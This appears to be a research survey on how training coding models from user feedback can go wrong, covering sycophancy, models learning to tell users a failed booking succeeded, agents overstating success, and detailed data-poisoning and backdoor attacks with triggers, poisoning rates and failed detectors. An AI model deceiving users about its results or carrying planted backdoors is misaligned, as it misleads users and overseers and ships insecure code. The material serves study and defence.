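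Once users have accepted insecure code, agents can spread it without further training. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared agents' work in projects with secure and insecure existing code. New code was less secure in the insecure projects, by an average of 7.8% for web backends and 35.4% for additions to C and C++ projects. The agents could identify the relevant defect in at least 64.2% of cases but still wrote the vulnerable pattern, and when asked why, they cited the existing code style as a main reason. A general reminder about security reduced the effect but did not remove it. Training on user feedback could compound the harm if users approve the new code because it matches the rest of the project, since their approval would reward the model for copying the flaw.

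### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval misleading a provider involves a chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its model GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, which is a bias in the sense above. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, including this one, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its account includes no test of the update without the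 thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations that informed release approval measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

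Like Cursor's test of Composer, the A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give flattery a thumbs up, training produces a flattering model, and that model then wins the test for the same reason. In a test of two coding agents, one that wrote insecure code would likewise win if users liked the code.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then made several commitments:

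- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Expert testers' impressions get more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes will cover even subtle changes and describe known limitations.

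In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

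### Training that singles out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on feedback can also make a model behave badly towards only a few users, which is harder to notice than flattering everyone. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a language model rated its replies on their behalf, and the researchers used KTO to train the Llama model on the best and worst conversations.

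In one of their four scenarios, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When the model reported the error, the simulated user tended to give negative feedback. Over several rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A coding agent is in a similar position when a test fails in a log that the user never opens. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions. That analysis does not show that training on feedback caused the behaviour.

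In another scenario, users described personal problems to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible, so that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. The trained model encouraged these users' harmful wishes and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

Such a small group can matter because the model can treat users differently. If it had to give everyone the same advice, the other 98% would decide the outcome. But the conversations contained clues about each user's character, so the model could tell the two groups apart and earn the highest reward from each. The effect persisted even when the clues did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. Programmers reveal similar information about themselves. For example, a user who writes "just make the tests pass, I won't read the code"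 has told the agent which shortcuts will go unnoticed.

The researchers tried two countermeasures. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. They then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

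This is an early result from simulated users only. They gave the ratings the researchers had instructed them to give, and Williams and colleagues themselves call one of the scenarios unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than real ones from the start of a conversation, which could make manipulation look too easy. But it also found that real users and models made each other more sycophantic over time, whereas models became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. Simulations could therefore also underestimate the problem.

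Later work with real users supports parts of the result. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward. Liu and colleagues found a similar bias in public chatbot logs, where requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

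None of these studies found a model that singled out susceptible users in the way Williams and colleagues describe. The closest evidence about code is an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and programming questions. Those evaluators did not depend on the code for their own work, so they may have been easier to mislead than programmers who do.

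Training on users' verdicts can also improve a coding agent. After Span-KTO, the Qwen team's agent solved more tasks and communicated better when it failed. But the team trained on a fixed set of stored conversations. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the harmful behaviour grew over repeated rounds in which the model could try new behaviour and learn from the response. Cursor's live training also runs in repeated rounds.

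## Poisoning a model through its feedback channel

Users who approve bad code usually do so by mistake, but an attacker can do it on purpose. The attacker opens an account, agrees to share data, and sends feedback designed to change what the model writes for everyone else.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might leave out a security check only in files that import a certain payment library. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is how often inputs with the trigger produce the planted behaviour.

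A programmer who approves insecure code without seeing the flaw adds bias to the data but does not poison it. A harder case is a group of programmers who agree to reject every suggestion that uses a web framework they dislike. The provider records the same clicks whatever their motive. If each would have rejected those suggestions anyway, the feedback is honest, though it comes from an unrepresentative group. If they reject code they would otherwise have used, to steer the model, they are poisoning it, even if the model's code stays good.

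Poisoning doesn't always create a backdoor, since an attacker may want the model to prefer an insecure setting wherever it applies, not only when a trigger appears. The distinction is less clear when the trigger is as common as the import of a popular library. Prompt injection is a separate kind of attack, in which text in the input causes the model to follow the attacker's instructions without changing its weights.

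### What an attacker can control

| The attacker controls | Where it enters | What the attacker cannot choose |
|---|---|---|
| Public code or text | Pretraining, or fine-tuning on scraped files | Whether and when a provider collects it |
| The corrected text | Fine-tuning on users' final code, or a store of examples | Which corrections the provider keeps |
| The prompt and the rating | Preference training or reinforcement learning | The output, which the model writes |

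An attacker can plant public code without an account, but then has to wait for a provider to scrape it. By sending corrections instead, the attacker can pick a product, write the exact text the model will learn to produce, query the next version to see whether the attack worked, and try again. An attacker who can submit only ratings is limited to rewarding what the model has already written.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an even weaker attacker, a hired rater who can change only the label on a given pair of answers, and calls this arguably the most realistic case. Users of a coding tool have more power because they also write the prompt. In a completion tool, they control all the code around the cursor.

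### Earlier attacks on public code and human ratings

The first attacks on code models used public code. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) poisoned 0.2% of the code used to fine-tune a 350-million-parameter model, to make it suggest code with one of four known security flaws. When the poison contained openly insecure code, the model wrote at least one insecure completion in ten tries for 42% of the relevant prompts. A stealthier kind of poison succeeded for 20%. By July 2026, enough attacks on completion models had been published for *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) to use eight in its experiments.

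Poisoned web text can also affect agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the planted behaviour was to download and run a program the attacker chose. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

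*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied data that users submit, and pointed out that OpenAI was training on its customers' prompts. It showed that about 100 poisoned examples in a training set of roughly 5,000 could make a model classify hostile texts as positive whenever the texts mentioned a chosen name. A model with 3 billion parameters made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

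Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to prompts and prefers the harmful answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or 212 conversations, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. But the backdoor reached the final chatbot only when about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. The attacker can't directly influence the last stage of training, in which the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them.

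### Planting code through corrections

Sun and colleagues tested an attack by someone who controls the corrected text. To avoid endangering users of a commercial product, they built their own completion service around a 350-million-parameter model. They simulated the feedback by cutting each of 394,471 Python functions from open-source projects at a random point, then treating the first part as a user's unfinished code and the rest as the user's correction. They split the functions into five batches and trained the model on one batch after another, as a provider would in successive rounds. Their training method replays some earlier examples so that the model forgets less.

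The team planted three behaviours:

- When a comment announced an encrypted connection, the model chose a protocol that has long been insecure.
- When the code imported a popular plotting library, the model advertised a different one.
- When the code checked for a popular AI library, the model installed a package with a nearly identical name, which an attacker could have published.

In the first experiment, only the last batch contained poisoned samples. At the lowest rate, there were nine of them among 85,082.

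| Planted behaviour | Success at 0.01% | Success at 0.1% | Success at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure protocol | 68.6% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Advertisement | 20.5% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Lookalike package | 28.7% | 94.0% | 99.2% |

The unpoisoned model never produced any of the three. The researchers added the trigger to the end of every piece of unfinished code in their test set, so the figures measure how reliably the trigger works, not how often users would encounter it. Even a rare trigger can matter in a large product. If one in 10,000 of Tab's 400 million daily requests contained the trigger, and the model wrote the planted code in response to 68.6% of them, it would do so about 27,000 times a day.

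The experiment favored the attacker in some ways. The model was tiny by current standards, and it went through the data five times. It also trained in batches of only four samples, so each poisoned sample made up at least a quarter of its batch.

In a second experiment, the team poisoned the first batch and then trained the model on clean ones:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoning rate | After the poisoned batch | After one clean batch | After two | After four |
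|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure protocol | 0.01% | 79.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure protocol | 0.1% | 98.7% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 2.9% |
| Insecure protocol | 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Advertisement | 0.01% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Advertisement | 0.1% | 90.8% | 41.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Advertisement | 1% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 31.0% |
| Lookalike package | 0.01% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
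| Lookalike package | 0.1% | 98.9% | 72.1% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Lookalike package | 1% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 91.8% |

The effects of the smallest doses disappeared within two clean rounds, whereas those of two of the three largest hardly faded. When the team poisoned the fifth batch as well, the behaviours returned. At the 0.01% rate, success rose to 67.1%, 18.8% and 21.0%, slightly less than a single dose in the last batch had achieved, so the earlier dose had given no lasting benefit. An attacker using small doses would have to keep sending them, which takes more effort and gives the provider more chances to notice.

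### Poisoned examples in a store

Sun and colleagues also attacked an example retriever, which can pass one user's corrected code on to others without retraining. They rebuilt Jigsaw, which writes code for the data-analysis library Pandas, using GPT-3.5 as its model. Jigsaw adds the four most similar stored examples to each prompt. The team submitted 94 poisoned corrections along with 184,322 ordinary queries, and the system stored 88 of the 94.

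The store then returned at least one poisoned example for 52% or 64% of the 340 test requests, depending on the similarity measure. The model produced the attacker's intended result much less often, in between 0.6% and 8.8% of test requests across four kinds of attack, from spam to a dangerous file operation.

The model almost never copied a spam message or link when only one of the four examples was poisoned with it, but it did so about 95–97% of the time when all four were.

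Honest feedback offers little protection here. A retriever selects the closest match, so one poisoned example can outrank thousands of honest ones about other tasks. The attacker's queries described the same tasks as the test requests, so an attack with less similar queries would do worse. The damage is easier to repair, though, because the provider can delete a bad example from the store without retraining.

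### Three detectors that failed

Sun and colleagues also tried three published methods for finding poisoned samples. They used a poisoning rate of 1%, which should have made detection easier than at the lower rates. Activation clustering sorts samples into two groups by the model's internal representations of them. Spectral signatures looks for outliers in those representations. ONION looks for words or symbols that seem out of place in their context. The ranges in the table cover two of the backdoors and two of the attacks on stored examples.

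| Method | Poison it flagged | Clean data it flagged | Data it discarded when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 3.5–43.7% | 4.8–45.1% | 35.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.3–3.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| ONION | 17.9–55.0% | 46.0–46.2% | 46.0% |

A method that flagged data at random would catch the same share of poisoned and clean data. Activation clustering did slightly worse than chance in all four tests, and spectral signatures was barely better. ONION had a small advantage on the two backdoors, where it flagged 51.9% and 55.0% of the poison, but it did much worse than chance on the stored examples and would also discard nearly half of the honest feedback. None of the three methods considered who had sent a sample. They search for oddities, and the poisoned samples contained ordinary-looking code, so it isn't surprising that they failed.

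### Attacking with ratings alone

An attacker who can only rate outputs first has to get the model to write the bad code. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used prompts that led the model to choose between a normal answer and the attacker's version, ideally about equally often. They then simulated an attacker who approved the attacker's version and disapproved of the normal answer. If the model never writes the attacker's version, the attacker has nothing to reward, and if it always does, it has little left to learn. GPT-5 wrote the attacker's version in 43% of tries, so this step also works on a much stronger model than the ones they trained.

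For most of the experiments, the team used KTO, the method that learns from single verdicts, to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of general chatbot conversations. In the programming experiment, the poisoned ratings were meant to teach the model to write code that switches off the check that a website is genuine before exchanging data with it. After training, the model did this in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests.

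| Planted content | Poisoned ratings | Kind of test | Answers with the planted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| False claims | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
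| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 11% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

False claims transferred poorly to open-ended questions. Even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned before this training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something that contradicts what it has learned. This is a concern for code models, which have already been trained on many insecure programs, so poisoned feedback would only need to make them write insecure code more often.

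The experiment also shows that an attacker gains from controlling the text. When the team put false statements about the animal directly into the training data, again poisoning 200 of 2,000 examples, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers.

The result with DPO, which learns from pairs of outputs, was 11%, far below the 65% with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. A provider that uses DPO may therefore be much safer from this attack, but the team tested DPO only on the invented animal. The difference could be smaller with code, where KTO was most effective.

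The 60% result is a reason to be cautious about ratings, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to a commercial product. The attacker supplied one rating in ten, a share that would be hard to reach in a popular tool. The honest ratings came from general conversations, so probably few of them concerned the programming task under attack.

### Can honest users drown out an attacker?

Many people consider it safe to train on user feedback. They argue that attackers are few, that the attackers' effect depends on their share of the data, and that feedback from the many honest users pushes the model back towards good behaviour.

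An attacker may not need many accounts. Sun and colleagues estimate that about ten malicious accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data. The estimate follows from the 0.01% poisoning rate in their experiment and assumes that a malicious account sends as much feedback as an honest one. At $100 a year, the price they give for GitHub Copilot, ten subscriptions would cost $1,000 a year. One person could run all ten, or use a single account that sends ten times as much feedback.

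Experiments have given the least support to the claim that an attacker's share of the data determines the effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more clean text but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. The attack aimed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. It worked reliably at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

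The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Hillel and colleagues found something similar for ratings. After training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, their model chose the false financial news in 73% of cases, compared with 34% before training. It was choosing between two answers, so guessing would have produced 50%. The result doesn't cover code or open-ended writing.

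Some evidence suggests that an attacker must poison a substantial share of the feedback. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the preference data to affect the final chatbot. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that misleading a model trained on stored preferences may take many poisoned ones. Corrections that the model learns to copy are probably more dangerous than ratings that first pass through a reward model.

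Even if the number of poisoned examples is what counts, the attacker's share affects how many get into the training set. Suppose a provider draws N examples at random from U equally active accounts, and an attacker owns a of them. The expected number of poisoned examples is

k = N · a / U.

If an attacker controls ten of 100,000 accounts and the provider trains on 85,082 examples, k is about 8.5, close to the nine in the experiment. If the service grows to a million users and trains on ten times as many examples, the same ten accounts still supply about 8.5. They are now only 0.001% of accounts, but the findings of Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack might work just as well. If the provider instead keeps training on 85,082 examples, the attacker can expect to place fewer than one. Adding honest users therefore reduces the number of poisoned examples only if the training set grows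 more slowly than the number of users.

Honest feedback can counteract poisoned feedback only if it concerns the same situation. In the fine-tuning experiment, the only clean examples that increased in number were harmless requests. The number of refusals of harmful requests, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, always matched the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute poison, but not what a large amount of contrary feedback would do. Honest users seldom encounter a rare trigger, so it will receive almost no contrary feedback.

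When users do see the planted code, their feedback works well against spam but poorly against hidden flaws, because they can reject only what they notice. Under the simplified reward for Tab, normal code that users accept 70% of the time earns 0.45 on average. If the planted version contains an obvious advertisement and acceptance falls to 10%, it earns −0.15, and honest feedback soon trains the model out of producing it. If it contains a security flaw that few users spot and acceptance falls only to 60%, it earns 0.35. That drop in reward is a sixth of the drop for the advertisement, and a few enthusiastic attackers could cancel it.

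### How real products differ from the experiments

Commercial training is harder to poison, partly because its batches are so large. In each cycle, Composer learns from billions of tokens of user interactions, so a single user's reaction has very little influence on the update. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned samples when many of them are in the same batch. They suspect that an attack succeeds only after a certain number of successive updates containing poisoned samples. If so, an attacker would achieve little with feedback that all lands in one large update, but could spread the same feedback over many cycles. No published experiment has tested this with anything like Composer's volume of data.

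Release tests can catch some attacks. If a model prefers an insecure setting in general, any test that covers that setting will reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned agents' underlying models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A security test might well include an encrypted connection, which would expose the insecure protocol in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but it is unlikely to include a file path with a particular company's name.

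Frequent retraining helps both the company and the attacker. The effects of small doses of poison faded after one or two rounds of clean training, and a company that trains every few hours can replace a poisoned model quickly. But the attacker also gets a new version to test every few hours and another chance to send poison with each cycle.

A later training stage can also remove a backdoor if the attacker cannot poison that stage too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Poisoning about 90 of 24,500 fine-tuning examples made the attack work over 90% of the time, but later preference training on clean data reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

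Poisoning both stages changed the result. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning about 22 fine-tuning examples and at most 1% of the preference pairs was enough for almost complete success. With preference pairs alone, complete success required poisoning 2% of them. Poisoning the reward model alone failed even at 5%, but it worked when combined with poisoned fine-tuning data.

These experiments did not involve code, but they matter for a provider that uses corrections for fine-tuning and ratings for a later training stage. One account can supply both kinds of feedback, so testing each stage separately would underestimate the risk.

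### Attacks on deployed tools

None of these studies describes a real attacker who poisoned a deployed code model through user feedback. Such an attack could have gone undetected, because a planted flaw looks much like the insecure code that models write anyway, and a provider may never trace it to the accounts that caused it.

The closest well-known precedent is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut Tay down in 2016, after 16 hours online, because conversations with hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. Everyone could see the result, whereas someone attacking a code model would want the effect to go unnoticed.

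Documented attacks on coding tools have taken more direct routes than training. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. It also describes an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make OpenAI's agent Codex install a malicious package. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that no model provider had yet solved prompt injection, and that every new input to a coding agent is another possible way in.

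*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on training in which poisoned datasets or model checkpoints make a coding agent run malicious code. Someone who can supply a whole dataset or checkpoint has far more control than a user who sends feedback.

Attackers have good reason to prefer these routes. A tampered extension works as soon as someone installs it, while poisoned feedback has to get through filtering, training and release tests before it affects anyone. But Cursor could end the extension attack by removing one file. To remove a backdoor from the weights, the provider would have to find out which checkpoints were affected, then return to an older, unaffected one or retrain the model.

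## Screening feedback before it reaches training

Removing a backdoor from a trained model is expensive, so providers have a strong reason to stop poisoned feedback before training. Feedback moderation means deciding which feedback to train on, from which users, and how much weight to give it. A provider can examine the content (does this code contain malware or a password?), the signal (did the user mean this rating?) and the user (is this account trustworthy?).

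These questions can have different answers for the same piece of feedback. An honest programmer may leave a working password in a file. A teacher may sincerely approve a program full of security holes because it was meant as an exercise. A hostile user may give accurate ratings for months and lie about only one library.

### Why code is hard to moderate

Whether a line of code is safe depends on where it runs. Programmers testing against their own machine often add a line that switches off the check that a server is genuine, but the same line in a payment service would let attackers read the traffic. Experts can also disagree about whether a whole function is safe, with one objecting that it doesn't check its input and another replying that a different part of the program already has.

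Human review can't keep up either. Reviewing one in every thousand of Tab's 400 million daily requests for ten seconds each would take about 1,100 hours a day, the full-time work of roughly 140 people. Ten seconds is also too short to find a subtle flaw. A provider that has promised to keep its customers' code confidential may not be able to let reviewers see it.

### Rules and anomaly filters

Most screening therefore starts with cheap automatic checks:

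| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Broken or unfinished code | Malicious code that runs |
| Secret scanning | Keys and passwords in a recognisable format | A password that looks like an ordinary word, or a confidential algorithm |
| Duplicate removal | The same correction sent hundreds of times | The same idea in reworded code |
| Perplexity filter | Text that is improbable in its surroundings | Planted code that resembles normal code |

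Rules like these can restrict an attacker. The copy of Jigsaw that Sun and colleagues attacked rejected corrections that changed more than 25 characters, so they had to shorten a malicious web address. But they could also work out the rules before attacking. They submitted harmless samples that broke the suspected rules to different degrees, waited for the next update, and checked which samples had taken effect.

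Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. ONION uses it to judge each sample on its own, so it flags many normal but unusual words, and it failed in the tests reported in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper introduced KillBadCode, which adds up each word's effect on perplexity across the whole dataset, because an attacker's trigger disturbs the code repeatedly. KillBadCode then removes every sample that contains a suspicious word. In 20 tests, it found all the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged an average of 8.3% of the clean ones.

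Those tests covered tasks such as finding defects and searching for code, with triggers such as a meaningless statement that never runs. KillBadCode would probably do worse against a trigger like the import of a popular plotting library, which fits naturally into the surrounding code. If it did flag the import as suspicious, it would discard every clean file that uses the library. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes CodePurify, which wastes less data by cutting out the suspicious words and having a language model repair the code.

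### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million feedback samples are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest samples. It flags 90 malicious samples and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

In general, if a share p of the samples is malicious, and the detector flags a share t of the malicious samples and a share f of the honest ones, the share of correct flags is

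pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For half the flags in this example to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 honest samples. At KillBadCode's average rates, it would flag about 83,000 samples to find the 100 malicious ones.

How much this matters depends on what the provider does with the flagged samples. Discarding all 10,089 would remove only 1% of the honest feedback, which is a reasonable loss. But ten malicious samples would remain, one more than the smallest number that worked for Sun and colleagues, although their dataset was much smaller. Checking the flagged samples by hand at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

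Suspending accounts after a single flag would be much worse. If the million samples come from 10,000 accounts that each sent 100, an honest account has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Counting flags per account works far better. If one account sent all 100 malicious samples, it would receive about 90 flags, while honest accounts would average one, so a limit of ten would separate them almost perfectly. This calculation assumes that the attacker uses one account and that false flags fall at random on honest users, and neither is likely in practice.

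### From Tay to BlenderBot 3

The best-known failure of moderation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that was programmed to learn from the people it talked to. Microsoft had to shut it down in 2016, soon after launch. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reports that Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's tweets.

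Some of the offensive tweets repeated what users had told Tay to say, which required no learning. Tay composed others itself, but Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. The case shows how quickly hostile users can organise, but it is weak evidence about poisoning a model through training.

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta later tested whether a program can learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), they trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user, and half the users were trolls. The ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

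To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They could then remove individual labels that conflicted with the predictions, or all the labels of any user with too many conflicts. A combined method removed the worst users first and then the conflicting labels of everyone else. The table gives the classifier's error rate after training:

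| Filtering | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Single labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Worst users, then single labels | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method worked best against most trolls because someone who lies once tends to lie again. Against ordinary trolls it removed 83% of the bad labels, but almost half of the labels it removed were correct.

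In the last column, all of these filters made the classifier worse than no filtering did. Ju and colleagues point out that the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this subtle kind, so the checking model had no examples from which to learn the right answer. An attacker who approves a flaw in a rarely used kind of code would exploit the same gap.

Meta also collected data from real users through BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that it put on a public website in August 2022 (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from people who had agreed to share them. About 30% of participants had adversarial or toxic conversations.

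Users in adversarial conversations still gave some useful feedback. Paid raters approved of 80.9% of the replies these users had liked, compared with 76.6% of the replies that had no feedback. The difference was larger in ordinary conversations, 91.7% compared with 84.8%. A provider that banned everyone who behaved badly would therefore lose some sincere ratings.

Filtering by user helped only slightly. A reward model trained on the users' thumbs up and thumbs down agreed with the paid raters in 80.7% of test cases. Removing users whose ratings often conflicted with a model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training only on paid raters' labels gave 88.8%, although there were just 22,928 of them, about a quarter as many as the users had supplied. Combining both sources gave 89.2%. The test favours the paid labels because paid raters also labelled the test cases. Even so, a provider may gain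 more from collecting a modest number of careful judgements than from filtering a large number of casual ones.

### Trust scores, caps and fake accounts

A provider can also score each account's reliability and give less weight to feedback from low-scoring accounts. One way to compute this trust score is to estimate, for each possible correct answer, how often the rater gives each response. A rater who clicks at random gives the same mix of responses whatever the correct answer is. But many such methods assume that raters make mistakes independently, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that colluding raters can be especially damaging to them. Attackers who always agree with one another can appear reliable.

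Coding tools also lack the overlapping judgments that these methods need. Paid raters often judge the same items, but two programmers rarely receive the same suggestion in the same file. The provider would have to compare each user's feedback with a model's prediction, as Ju and colleagues did, and the prediction is least reliable for unusual code.

Capping each account's contribution is simpler. If an account can supply at most ten samples to a training run, an attacker needs at least ten accounts to place 100. But the cap also discards much of the feedback from honest people who use the tool all day.

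Attackers can get around caps and trust scores with a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many accounts. Creating the accounts costs almost nothing when the tool is free. Sun and colleagues note that if the tool requires a subscription, the attacker can recover some of the money by selling the accounts afterwards. Spreading 100 malicious samples over 100 accounts would also defeat the limit of ten flags, because each account would get at most one flag for its malicious sample.

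Sun and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from trusted accounts, such as verified users, and training a model to flag feedback that differs from theirs. They concede that an attacker could buy or borrow accounts from normal users, but expect the method to make attacks harder. The method may also flag honest feedback from people outside the trusted group if it differs from the group's feedback.

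### A model as reviewer

A language model can review feedback in more depth than a fixed rule can, and Dong and colleagues use one to check Echo's training examples. When reviewing content, it can consider whether the surrounding file is a test. But it may miss whatever an honest programmer would miss, and an attacker can put instructions to it in a comment.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested a reviewer model that screens user feedback before an agent trains on it. A small agent attempted shopping tasks for simulated users during the day and trained each night on the attempts the reviewer accepted. The reviewer read the user's request and reaction but not the agent's work, and it could answer that the reaction was unclear. Kongsilp kept the reviewer's weights fixed so that the agent's training could not change how the reviewer judged it.

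One version of the reviewer gave a verdict on only 30% of the reactions in a preliminary test and mistook 2.9% of the negative ones for approval. Still, users often thanked the agent out of politeness for failed attempts, and the reviewer accepted some of these as successes. Three of the five agents trained this way collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five agents trained with it did nearly as well as agents trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly declined, apparently because the reviewer accepted too few examples, and by day 60 they were no better than agents that judged their own work.

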